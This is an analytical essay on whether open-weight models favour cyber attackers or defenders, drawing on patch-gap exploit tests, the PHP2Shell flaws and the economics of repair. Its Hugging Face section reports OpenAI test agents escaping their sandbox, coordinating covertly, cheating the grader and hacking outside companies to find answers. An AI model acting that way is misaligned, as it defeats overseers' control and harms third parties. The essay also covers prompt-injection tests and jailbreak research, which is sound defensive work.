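Getting the same model on the same day can help attackers and defenders very differently, depending on how much work each still has to do. Suppose a criminal gang and a company that makes hospital booking software download the same model and find the same flaw in the software that day. The gang can attack that night. The company has to write a repair, check that it doesn't lose anybody's appointments and persuade every hospital to install it. But if the company had run the model before selling the software, it might have fixed the flaw before the gang could find it.

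### What each side has to do

Attackers can choose where to attack and need only one exploit that works, as Zhang writes, while defenders have to guard every way in. A company that repairs 99 of its 100 dangerous flaws can still lose its customers' records through the last one. This advantage is smaller when attackers must get through several layers of protection. To steal patient records, a gang may have to get into an employee's computer, reach the server that holds the records and copy them, and the hospital can stop the attack at any of these steps.

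Mistakes usually do more harm to defenders than to attackers. If an exploit fails, the attacker can often try again. A faulty repair can stop a hospital from admitting patients, so defenders have to test repairs before installing them. For the same reason, they can't just hand the work to an AI agent. Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack*, an opinion piece, cites an experiment in which AI agents responded to simulated break-ins using evidence that included hostile text meant to mislead them. All four models identified the real threat when they acted. But GPT-5.2 acted to contain an attack in every episode, before it had gathered evidence, and had a false-positive rate of 82.5%. At a real company, that could disconnect many healthy machines.

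Users then have to install the repair, and they have been getting slower. Tech Trenches cites figures from the telecoms company Verizon for the year to October 2025. The median time to fix a flaw rose from 32 days to 43. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that the US government lists as already exploited, down from 38% a year earlier.

Publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, because they can compare the old code with the new. Anyone who has not yet installed the update is then in more danger than before it came out.

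Defenders have advantages beyond the numbers and computing power that Saxe lists. A company has the source code of its own software, while an outsider may have only the finished program, which is much harder to read. With open-source software, both sides can read the code. The company can also test its software and fix flaws before release, so that users don't have to install a patch for them and attackers can't study the patch to find them.

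A defender can also remove a flaw for everyone who uses the software, while an attacker has to break into each target separately. Willison points out that this makes widely used open-source libraries more valuable, because money that anyone spends on securing them benefits all their users. This advantage is much smaller for a program that only one hospital uses.

Most of the attackers' advantages matter in the days and weeks after somebody finds a flaw, while the defenders' advantages build up more slowly as they remove flaws. The same model could therefore help attackers first and defenders later.

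### How the balance changes as both sides do more

Computer security researchers have long published software flaws so that people can fix them. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe examined this practice in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) and concluded that publishing a software flaw often helps defenders more than attackers, but that nobody should assume the same of AI research.

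Publishing a model that is good at hacking makes it easier to find thousands of flaws that nobody has listed, in products whose owners have had no warning. By contrast, a researcher who publishes a flaw describes one fault in a product with a known owner, who has often already prepared a repair. The security tradition of publishing flaws also includes a delay before publication. The closest equivalent for a model is probably early access for defenders, so the tradition supports immediate release less than it first seems to.

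In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Dafoe asked who gains when attackers and defenders both put in more effort. In their simple models of cyberattacks and ground invasions, extra effort favours the attacker when both sides are doing little and the defender when both are doing a lot. AI that lets everyone search for flaws much harder might therefore help attackers at first and defenders later.

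A simplified version of their reasoning about cyberattacks shows why. Suppose a program has N dangerous flaws and each side has a chance p of finding any one of them. If defenders repair everything they find in time, attackers can use a flaw only if they have found it and the defenders have missed it, which has a probability of p(1 − p). The chance that attackers have at least one usable flaw is then:

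1 − (1 − p(1 − p))^N

If defenders repair only a share r of what they find, p(1 − p) becomes p(1 − rp). With ten flaws, the results are as follows:

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Defenders repair all they find | Defenders repair 90% | Defenders repair half |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 9% | 9% | 10% |
| 10% | 61% | 61% | 63% |
| 50% | 94% | 96% | 99% |
| 90% | 61% | 85% | over 99% |
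| 99% | 9% | 68% | over 99% |

If defenders repair every flaw they find, attackers' chances of success rise and then fall as both sides get better at searching, as Garfinkel and Dafoe predict. If defenders repair only half, better searching never helps them, because attackers find the unrepaired flaws too. Even if defenders repair 90%, attackers still have a 68% chance of success when both sides find nearly every flaw. So giving both sides a better model eventually helps defenders only if they can repair flaws almost as fast as they find them.

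These numbers are calculated as if the two sides search independently, which is too pessimistic if they use the same model. A defender with the attackers' model will tend to find the same flaws they do, but will miss many of them with a weaker model. That is a good reason to give defenders comparable tools, though not necessarily the weights. The numbers are also too optimistic because they are based on a fixed number of flaws. Developers add flaws whenever they add code, so defenders can never finish finding them.

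### Turning repairs into attacks

The patch gap is the time between a security fix becoming public and reaching users. In October 2026, researchers at Epoch AI tested what an attacker with an open-weight model could do during this gap. They asked GLM-5.3 to attack Firefox, which has about 200 million users (Ament, Edelman and Barry, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, 2026). According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), Mozilla publishes fixes in Firefox's source code before it ships them, and describes them as ordinary improvements to attract less attention.

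For each version of Firefox, the researchers gave the model only information that was public on that version's release day. They told it to look for fixes that users did not have yet and let it work unaided for up to 48 hours. It had to build a web page that would copy files from the computer of anyone who opened it, even if they clicked nothing.

GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. The researchers presented the work as a security exercise, and no company hosting the model, including Z.AI, refused or intervened. Such attacks previously required scarce expertise and a lot of time, or access to a restricted model.

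The $1,000 excludes a lot of preparation. The researchers spent more than $100,000 on Firefox altogether, including early trials and building a realistic environment to test the attacks. They meant to imitate an unsophisticated hacker, but few such hackers would spend that much before their first success. A professional group might, and could then reuse its setup or sell it.

The attacks on the most recent versions also relied on a second flaw that nobody had published. Ament and colleagues reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October in Firefox 159. The fix should make similar attacks harder, so in this case outsiders' use of an open-weight model also helped defenders.

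GLM-5.3 failed against Google's Chrome browser, although the researchers spent about $100,000 on computing there too. They don't find this very reassuring, because better instructions or a better model might succeed, and Moonshot has since published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. They also draw no conclusion about how open-weight models affect the overall balance between attackers and defenders. They measured how fast one kind of attack had become, but not how much the same model could speed up repairs.

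Keeping source code private offers less protection than it used to. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* reports that Claude Mythos Preview built working exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches and 8 of 21 Windows patches, even though Microsoft does not publish Windows source code. Epoch AI has not tried this with an open-weight model, but Ament and colleagues expect the threat to grow as those models improve.

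Anthropic notes that, besides building an exploit, an attacker has to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. But building the exploit was the step that most depended on rare skills, and it has become much easier.

Ament and colleagues recommend that software makers keep repairs private until they are ready to ship, and then ship them faster. Firefox and Chrome now update every week, which may still be too slow. If a repair is public for five days before the next update, an attacker who needs two days to build the exploit has three days to use it, and longer against anyone who puts off restarting the browser. Outsiders normally check each change to an open-source project as it goes in, so if repairs were kept secret, some of that checking would have to happen later or among fewer people.

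### Cheap discovery and expensive repair

In a paper from May 2026, Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, argue that AI has moved the main difficulty in software security from finding flaws to dealing with them. By "bugonomics" they mean the economics of finding, proving and fixing flaws. All three have ties to security companies, but much of their argument is simple accounting. They divide the cost of a search for flaws into five parts:

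C_total = C_G + C_V + C_I + C_R + C_T

C_G is the cost of generating reports of possible flaws, C_V of checking which flaws are real, C_I of finding out how much harm a flaw could do, C_R of preparing a repair with tests, and C_T of reviewing the repair and getting it to users. AI has greatly reduced C_G. The other four costs still depend heavily on people, although AI can help by drafting repairs and writing tests.

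Pesoli and colleagues' best example is an earlier search of Firefox, in which Claude Opus 4.6 examined nearly 6,000 files in two weeks. Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports, and 22 of them identified security vulnerabilities, so Mozilla had to read about five reports for each vulnerability. They estimate that checking 112 reports could cost between $5,600 and $56,000, depending on how long each check takes and who does it.

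Suppose that running the model costs $10,000 and that an expert paid $200 an hour takes one hour to check each report. Each real vulnerability then costs about $1,470 to find and confirm, excluding repairs. If the model were free, that cost would fall only to about $1,020. If it also produced twice as many reports without finding more real vulnerabilities, the cost would rise to about $2,040.

Reviewers seem to waste less time on findings from newer models, since most of the serious ones they checked in Mythos Preview's open-source scan were real. Better accuracy makes checking faster, but it also means more real flaws to repair, and in that scan repairs were already far behind.

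Mozilla could handle so many findings from Mythos Preview because it had already built most of what it needed. Pesoli and colleagues describe a system that generates tests, runs many searches at once, removes duplicates and tracks each repair until release. A volunteer who maintains a small library has no such system and must work out how the suspect code works, check which versions it affects and make sure the repair does not break other people's programs, often at night or on weekends. Pesoli and colleagues want the companies that depend on such libraries to pay for this work.

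If that is right, giving more people a model that finds flaws will not help defenders much unless somebody also pays for repairs. More access could even do harm, because each additional user can send more reports to the same few maintainers. But outsiders can also use the model to prepare tested repairs, which would save maintainers time.

Pesoli and colleagues are more reassuring about attackers. In 2024, an exploit dealer was offering $5 million to $7 million for a working attack on the iPhone, far more than anyone would pay for a report of a possible flaw. In the earlier Firefox work, several hundred attempts to build exploits, costing about $4,000, produced only two crude ones, and those worked only in a test version with security features removed. By October, though, part of the attackers' work had also become cheap, with GLM-5.3 getting past the protections of ordinary versions for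 about $1,000 each. That figure is compatible with the dealer's prices, because an exploit that lasts until next week's update is worth much less than one nobody knows about.

### Whether extra computing helps both sides

Attackers can often do better by using more computing power. Tech Trenches cites work by AISI researchers who raised the budget for simulated attacks from 10 million tokens to 100 million. Performance improved by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. If defence did not improve in the same way, defenders' greater computing power would help them less than Saxe and Zuckerberg suppose.

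In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) compared how AI models perform at attack and defence. The attack tasks were 39 hacking puzzles in which a model has to break into a system or program and recover hidden text. The defence tasks were 31 questions about break-ins at a fictional company, to be answered by searching the company's logs. Both sets came from public competitions. They let each model spend up to a set amount per task, usually $2.10, and then worked out how it would have scored had it stopped at $0.80.

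| Model | Attack score at $0.80, then with the full budget | Defence score at $0.80, then with the full budget |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6%, then 74.4% | 91.3%, then 93.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76.1%, then 86.3% | 73.0%, then 73.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5%, then 94.0% | 74.1%, then 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 43.9%, then 43.9% | 73.8%, then 77.8% |

Kassianik and colleagues conclude that more computing helps attackers more reliably than defenders, because defence depends on searching the right logs and knowing when to stop. Their results only partly support this. A larger budget raised Claude Opus 4.8's attack score much more than its defence score, but its defence score was already over 90% and had little room to rise. GPT-5.5 improved more on defence, probably because its attack score had little room to rise. DeepSeek V4 Pro's attack score could not have risen, because its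 budget for the attack tasks was only $0.75.

DeepSeek V4 Flash is the best evidence for their view. It had plenty of room to improve on defence, but when the researchers doubled its budget from $2.10 to $4.20, its score rose only from 73.0% to 73.9%, even though it made about 11% more searches and other tool calls.

The defence questions have been public since 2017, so some models may have learned the answers in training. Without access to the logs, Claude Opus 4.8 earned 50% of the points and GPT-5.5 earned 54.9%. The test also covers only the investigation of a break-in after it has happened. Using AI to search a company's own code for flaws is much more like the attack puzzles, and extra computing may well help just as much there. The paper is therefore weak evidence that computing power favours attackers in general, though it suggests that a security team can't make up for a model that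 investigates poorly by paying for more searches.

### The record since October

A wave of serious software flaws in October 2026 became known as "Black October". The best-known were two in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, explains that the pair, nicknamed PHP2Shell, had been in the software for more than ten years. Researchers found several bugs there in 2024, but they went unfixed because nobody could exploit them. In 2026 a team at the security company Calif used AI to help build working exploits and reported them to the PHP Foundation.

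*PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that PHP has only a small team of maintainers, some of whom had known about the problem for two years. Leaving a bug unfixed because nobody can exploit it is a reasonable way to save scarce time, but it becomes much riskier when a new model might find a way to exploit it. Maintainers of other old software probably have long lists of bugs they set aside for the same reason.

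Patches for PHP2Shell came out on 21 October. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attacks to 17 October and reports that mass activity began shortly after the release. Many servers were still running outdated versions of PHP. Some organisations acted before they knew whether they were safe. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites (Irei, 2026, *PHP2Shell postmortem*), and banks in Japan went offline.

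At first, the attacks did little damage. According to *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026), the internet company Cloudflare counted millions of attempts, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked. In *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow* (Greig, 2026), experts said that most of the circulating exploits worked only in ideal laboratory conditions. The security company Sophos reported a successful attack and then withdrew the report.

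Some attacks later succeeded. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported break-ins on decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable. On 28 October, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported that hackers linked to China had compromised 24 firewalls, with targets in four countries, and got into a network linked to the US government. In November, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) described another flaw that reopened the same route after the repair.

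PHP2Shell had mixed results for defenders. Well-meaning researchers found the exploits first, a fix was ready within months, and *PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026) describes mass patching around the world. But attackers had a four-day head start, and banks went offline for fear of what they might do. The case is also poor evidence about open weights, because The Next Web reported that the researchers' audits had used OpenAI and Google models, and it isn't clear what tools the attackers used.

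### Lambert's claim and his revision

On 6 October, two weeks before the PHP repairs, Lambert wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos Preview's weights in April. He thought there would have been more attacks and existing trends would have sped up, but without a sudden jump in danger. His evidence was GLM-5.3, which had been public for more than a month without much visible effect.

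Lambert returned to the claim on 30 October. He still thought the predictions of disaster were exaggerated, citing the podcaster Rob Wiblin's statement in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if Mythos fell into the hands of criminals or hostile states. But he now expected an expensive, forced change in how the whole industry works with software, and "fine" seemed to him the wrong word for that. He also gave more credit to people in AI safety who had predicted a period of instability without predicting collapse. He took reports that emergency security teams were overstretched as a sign that the system was working. He pointed out that a hacker using Epoch AI's Firefox attack would still have to get people to visit the web page.

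The revised view fits the events of October better, but it is harder to test because almost anything short of a collapse of public infrastructure would count as an expensive change to the industry. It also leaves open who would bear the expense. A large technology company can hire more engineers, but an overstretched hospital or volunteer maintainer may fall further behind.

### What a quiet few months can show

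GLM-5.3's weights have been public for about three months, and nobody has publicly tied a mass attack to the model. This is good evidence against predictions of frequent mass attacks, but very little evidence about rare ones. If the model caused one a month on average, and investigators always recognised its role, the chance of seeing none in three months would be e^(−3), or about 5%. If it caused one a year, the chance would be 78%.

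Investigators will not always recognise the model's role in an attack. If they could trace one attack in four to it, and attacks averaged one a month, there would be a 47% chance of three months passing without a public case. The true share may be lower than one in four. Saxe explains in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that criminals who use a closed model risk revealing their plans to the company that runs it. Those who run GLM-5.2 on eight specialised chips in a warehouse leave no records with any provider. Even if the victim finds the exploit, it doesn't usually show which model helped to write it.

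Public records also miss some of the most serious attacks. Pesoli and colleagues note that the most valuable exploits often go to groups that use them quietly against a few targets. Other attackers may not need new exploits, since stolen passwords and deceptive emails still work. In that case, the lack of a recorded surge in attacks would show that most criminals were not being held back by a shortage of exploits. That would be somewhat reassuring about open weights, but it could change as exploits get cheaper.

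Three months is also short compared with how long organisations take to respond. The median time to fix a flaw was 43 days, so many flaws found in October were still open in December. Counting attacks leaves out part of the harm, because a bank that shuts down for a day as a precaution loses money even if no one attacks it.

### Biology

Defenders' main advantages in software do not exist in biology. Developers can find and fix weaknesses in software before release and send every user an update afterwards, but nobody can do either for the human body. A Firefox patch costs almost nothing to copy, while each dose of a vaccine needs factories, transport and someone to inject it.

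During the COVID-19 pandemic, vaccines took far longer to test and distribute than to design. Scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and Moderna settled the design of its vaccine about two days later. Regulators approved the first fully tested vaccines in December, after trials in tens of thousands of people. A year later, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. A better AI model could have saved little time on the design. It might help more with planning trials or running factories, but people would still have to build the factories and wait to see whether the vaccine was safe.

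Amodei, too, expects a defence to take years. In the simple calculation about flaws, this is like the case where the defender can find nearly every weakness but fix almost none of them for months, so making both sides more capable mostly helps the attacker.

Attackers also have more to do in biology than in software. A software exploit is ready to use once it works, whereas someone planning a biological attack needs materials, equipment and practical laboratory skill. Advice from a model replaces only some of this, but the need for laboratory skill may offer less protection than it once did. Zhang reports that in OpenAI's 2025 tests of hands-on laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model. The best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. Answering questions about laboratory work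 is easier than doing it, so these scores do not show that a novice could succeed.

Some biological defences, such as cleaner indoor air, stocks of good masks and routine sewage testing, would help against many different viruses, so governments can put them in place before a dangerous model exists. But they are slow and expensive to build, and open weights would do little to speed them up. Glasswing's partners used a five-month head start to repair a great deal of software, but five months would be far too short to fit air filters in a country's hospitals and schools. After a few months of early access for defenders, a developer could therefore reasonably publish the weights of a model that is good at hacking, and still withhold those of a model equally good at helping people make viruses.

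## What defenders can do with weights that they cannot do through a hosted service

In cybersecurity, a hosted model can often help a defender as much as a downloaded one. The clearest public case of a team that needed the weights is Hugging Face's investigation of a July 2026 break-in that started as a test of OpenAI's models.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an AI agent has to exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve hidden text as proof. To see the models' full ability, OpenAI had reduced their refusals and left off the filters it uses for customers. The agents were supposed to have no internet access. They could install software only through Artifactory, a program on OpenAI's network that fetched packages for them.

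OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents found flaws in Artifactory that let them reach the internet and leave messages for one another on a message board. They began doing this in May, during training. One OpenAI team noticed some of this activity that month, but the leaders who handled an Artifactory outage in early July did not know about the board. Staff rebuilt Artifactory and restarted the tests, and by 8 July the agents had a new board.

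The tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed there. Some agents looked for the answers elsewhere. On 9 July one of them took over a customer's application at Modal, a cloud company, and the agents later launched attacks from it. They guessed that Hugging Face might store ExploitGym's solutions. They found 14 working Hugging Face login tokens that users had exposed on the internet, and over the weekend of 11 July they exploited two previously unknown flaws in the way Hugging Face processed uploaded datasets. The first let them read secrets from its servers, and the second let them run commands there.

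The break-in did not improve their scores. Most of the agents had already obtained the hidden text by cheating, but they wrongly believed that OpenAI's grading program would also check how they got it. One agent wrote in its reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and then weighed that against the goal of finding a solution.

Hugging Face's monitoring, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, detected signs of the intrusion. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the monitoring rated their severity too low, so nobody understood the full extent of the attack while it was under way. The last action Hugging Face recovered dates from 13 July. The agents had opened five customer datasets, all apparently connected with hacking tests. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible.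 OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and OpenAI linked it to the break-in the next day.

Hugging Face's staff had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events to find out what the intruders had done. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that they first sent the material to Claude Opus and Fable. The logs were full of attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines and used it to rebuild the timeline, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. The attacking agents had encrypted much of their code and split it into pieces. According to the summary quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), open-weight models helped decipher most of it. Hugging Face's *Security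 incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

### What the case can show

The episode shows that safeguards can lock out an honest defender during an emergency, and that an open-weight model can do the work instead. It doesn't show that GLM-5.2 stopped the attack. Hugging Face recovered the agents' logs from the server at Modal while shutting the intrusion down, so the model mainly helped explain what had happened. That was still valuable, because a company can't be confident that intruders are out until it knows which credentials they took.

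Hugging Face is also an unusual victim, because its business is hosting AI models and it had the chips and engineers to get a very large one running within days. The attackers were unusual too. Hugging Face had suspected either a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model without any, but the agents were running on OpenAI's own computers. Keeping the weights of OpenAI's research model private did not prevent this attack.

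OpenAI already had a programme that gave vetted security teams hosted access to its models, but it brought in Hugging Face only after the break-in (OpenAI, 2026). Had Hugging Face joined earlier, it would probably have met fewer refusals and might have had a more capable model than GLM-5.2. But it would also have had to send its logs, including the credentials in them, to the company whose agents had broken in. Revoking the credentials first would have removed much of that danger, though perhaps not quickly enough for a team still working out which ones the attackers had.

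Vetted access could probably have solved the refusal problem, but only for a company that had applied in advance and was willing to share the evidence. Hugging Face advised defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines before an incident, and said the case was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

### Refusals

Other teams have had the same trouble. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, a letter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused a team's security requests, including one for a scan of a program called OpenWorker.

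Refusals depend on the developer's policy, though, and a company can host a permissive model as easily as a strict one. GLM-5.2 refused none of the exploit-building tasks in CAISI's tests, and a hosted copy presumably wouldn't have refused them either. Having the weights guarantees security teams and attackers alike that the permission will last, because they can keep the version they have and train out any refusal that blocks something important.

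### Data that has to stay in house

Some defenders are not allowed to send their logs or code to an outside company, however permissive its model is. Downloading the weights doesn't solve this by itself, because they also need hardware that can run the model. APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026) describes a programmer who had built a bug-finding system and wanted to run it on an ordinary workstation. A smaller model wasn't capable enough, so the programmer used GLM-5.1 on Z.AI's chips throughout. Anyone who uses an open-weight model this way is using a hosted service, and the provider receives their code. A team that rents a cloud server controls the model but relies on the cloud company to protect the machine.

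For *Beyond Fable*, the security firm SRLabs used a small version of the Chinese model Qwen, with 35 billion weights, about 3 billion of them in use at a time. The firm ran it on a Mac laptop to review a financial app and a voting app, and no source code left the laptop. The model reported about as many problems as GLM-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 did in the cloud, including some they had missed. Counts of reported problems are weaker evidence than counts of real flaws, but the result suggests that a small defender may not need a server room. SRLabs got the best results by combining the local model with a stronger cloud model that never saw the code.

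A model that reads an attacker's files also has to resist instructions hidden in them. An email might contain a line telling any AI agent that opens it to forward the user's passwords. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks of this kind on GLM-5.2, hiding them in emails, calendar entries and documents, and none succeeded. When CAISI used an automated system to develop new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted them for longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the American closed ones. A team that keeps its data in house may therefore be using a model that is somewhat easier to manipulate, so the team should limit what the model can do with the files it reads.

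### Training on private records

A security team could also fine-tune a model on thousands of its own past alerts, each marked as a real attack or a false alarm. The model might then learn what normal activity looks like on the company's network. The alert records are sensitive, and so is the fine-tuned model, because language models sometimes reproduce parts of their training data.

Defenders have adapted open weights for security. In 2025, researchers at the networking company Cisco further trained the 8-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3.1 on a large collection of security writing. They reported that the resulting model, Foundation-Sec-8B, matched GPT-4o mini and a version of Llama almost nine times its size on some security tests. Cisco published the new weights so other defenders could train the model further on their own data.

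Fine-tuning is a real use of weights, but its advantage may not last. General models improve every few months and may overtake a specialised one, and a team has to repeat the training and checks each time it moves to a better base model. Often the team can get much of the benefit by including the relevant records in the request. GLM-5.2 can take in up to a million tokens, enough for a long history of alerts. Fine-tuning makes more sense for a narrow task that a team performs thousands of times a day, because a small specialised model can be much cheaper to run than a large general one.

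### A version nobody can withdraw

According to AISI, one benefit of open weights is that they give users a dependable base that no provider can change or retire. Defenders had reason to care about this in June 2026, when the US government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5. By the end of the month, officials had allowed only a limited return of the Mythos models, according to eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* (2026). A company outside the United States that had built its defences around one of those models could not have known when, or whether, it would regain access.

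A fixed version also saves repeated testing. A bank that has spent three months testing a model before deploying it will not want the provider to replace it a month later. The drawback is that the bank also keeps the model's faults, and a hacking model that was excellent in June can be well behind what attackers are using by December. Weights are therefore most useful as a reserve. A team can use the best hosted model day to day and switch to its own copy of a model if a provider, a government or a network failure cuts off access.

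### How well open models do defensive work

None of this helps much if the model is bad at the job. Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* (2026) compared how well open and closed models find a common website flaw. Suppose a shop shows a customer an invoice at an address ending in 1041. If the site doesn't check whose invoice it is, the customer can change the number to 1042 and read somebody else's. Such flaws are hard to find automatically because the code is missing a check and has no dangerous command to search for.

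Semgrep, which sells software for finding flaws, scored each model on precision (the share of its reports that were real) and recall (the share of the real flaws that it found). It combined the two in a measure called F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If code contains 20 flaws and a model reports 10, of which 5 are real, the model has a precision of 50%, a recall of 25% and an F1 score of 33%.

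| Model | Software around it | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | Semgrep's own system | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Semgrep's own system | 53% |
| GLM-5.2 | A basic program and a prompt | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Code | 37% |
| Claude Opus 4.8/4.7 | Claude Code | 28% |
| MiniMax M3 (open-weight) | A basic program and a prompt | 23% |
| GPT-5.5 | Probably OpenAI's Codex | 20% |

GLM-5.2 beat two of the leading closed models at finding flaws, at a cost of about 17 cents per flaw found. But GPT-5.5 did three times as well inside Semgrep's system, which first lists the places where a website accepts requests and then directs the model to them. Semgrep sells that system, so it has an interest in this conclusion. It also warned that the test covered one task, one dataset and one run.

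A month later, Semgrep's *Grounded or Gamed?* (2026) examined the most difficult program more closely, scanning it five times with each model. When Semgrep repaired a flaw that a model had reported, the model stopped reporting it, which suggests that it had understood the problem and was not just reacting to familiar code. But the program had 27 such flaws, and every model missed the same 19. GLM-5.2 found about four per scan on average, and six across all five scans. Claude Opus 4.8 found about four every time. A team using GLM-5.2 would therefore gain from running it repeatedly, which its low price makes practical. But a team using either GLM-5.2 or a closed model could not treat a clean scan as proof that the code was safe.

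Investigating an attack is closer to what Hugging Face needed. The data-analysis company Graphistry gave models 59 investigation challenges, and eWeek reports that GLM-5.2 solved 28, the most of any open-weight model and as many as some closed ones. Claude Opus solved 35 when it worked inside Graphistry's product, Louie.ai. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) described GLM-5.2 as level with leading American models, based on Graphistry's and Semgrep's results. That description is fair for these tasks, but CAISI found GLM-5.2 well behind the best closed models at building exploits.

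In all these tests, the software around the model matters about as much as the choice of model. The security researcher Vincenzo Iozzo also found that good surrounding software closes most of the gap between models in bug-finding. Tencent (2026) ran GLM-5.1 inside its own system of cooperating agents and solved 84.0% of the 1,506 tasks in CyberGym, the test of known flaws. Z.AI had reported 68.7% for the same model in Claude Code. Both companies had a product to promote, and part of the difference may come from how they set up their tests.

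Better software also improves closed models, so it does not put open ones ahead. It matters most to defenders who must keep their data in house and therefore cannot use hosted models. If a good system can bring a local model close to the best hosted ones, these defenders lose much less.

### What it costs to run a model

GLM-5.2 has about 750 billion weights. The version CAISI tested stores each weight in one byte, so it needs about 750 gigabytes of memory for the weights, while an ordinary laptop has 16 or 32. CAISI used Nvidia's H200 chips and newer ones. An H200 holds 141 gigabytes, so the weights alone would fill more than five of them, and servers usually have eight. Hugging Face used a compressed version with roughly four bits per weight, which needs a little over half as much memory.

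If an H200 rents for $3 an hour, eight would cost about $1,150 for a two-day investigation and $17,500 for a month of continuous use. At AISI's estimate of $46 for a long run on a hosted GLM-5.2, a team would have to do roughly 380 runs a month before the rented server became cheaper. Hosting companies can charge so little because many customers share their chips, while a defender's own chips are idle most of the time. For most small organisations, privacy and reliability are better reasons than price to run a large model themselves.

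One reader of Hugging Face's disclosure asked whether small defenders could analyse an attack like this without a server full of expensive chips. Another answered that four "sparks" were enough, presumably meaning Nvidia's DGX Spark desktop computers. Four of these have 512 gigabytes of memory in total, so the compressed model would fit, though it would run much more slowly than on a server.

Staff may be harder to find than hardware. eWeek points out that a team that runs its own model has to control who can use it, record what it does, watch for misuse and test it. A hosting company would do much of this for its customers. The team should also check the downloaded model for backdoors, which is difficult, and someone has to read the results. A hospital with two technicians would probably do better to hire a security company that already runs a model and can promise to keep the hospital's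 data separate.

### Research that needs weights

Safety researchers use weights to learn why a model misbehaves, whether it is hiding something and how to change it. Through a hosted service, they may find that a model lies in one situation, but they can't tell from its honest answers whether it would lie in a situation they haven't thought of.

With the weights, defenders can examine the computation that produces the answer. As a model processes a sentence, each layer produces a long list of numbers. Researchers can record these lists while the model tells the truth and while it lies, and train a small program to tell the two apart. They can then alter the numbers and see whether the model starts or stops lying. If it does, the numbers probably help cause the behaviour. Researchers can also use the weights to calculate prompts that break safeguards, as in the experiment with Vicuna-7B and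 Llama 2, and to fine-tune a model to bring out abilities it does not normally show.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that testing a model through prompts alone can mislead auditors. It says a serious audit needs access to the weights and internal computation, as well as to documents about how the developer trained and tested the model. The paper is about auditors, and it does not conclude that everybody should have the weights. It suggests that developers could run outsiders' analyses for them through a special interface, or let auditors work in a secure room under a legal agreement.

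Much of the research does not need a powerful model either. In an August 2026 Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents do safety research on small open models. The agents tried to reduce ten measurable failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced human researchers.

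Anthropic has full access to some of the world's most capable models, and its researchers still used small open ones for this work. Small models take little compute to experiment on, and because the weights are open, outsiders can check the results on the same models. The study is therefore good evidence that open models help safety research, but weak evidence for publishing the most capable ones. It also concerned failures that were already known and measurable. A method that makes a small model less sycophantic may not work on a large one that misbehaves in ways nobody has tested for.

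### Supervised access as a replacement

Some failures appear only in capable models. An 8-billion-weight model would not have escaped OpenAI's test environment, organised a message board and broken into another company, so researchers cannot learn much about that behaviour from small models. Publishing the weights of the model responsible would have been reckless. OpenAI instead brought in two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, which investigated the models' behaviour and published their own report.

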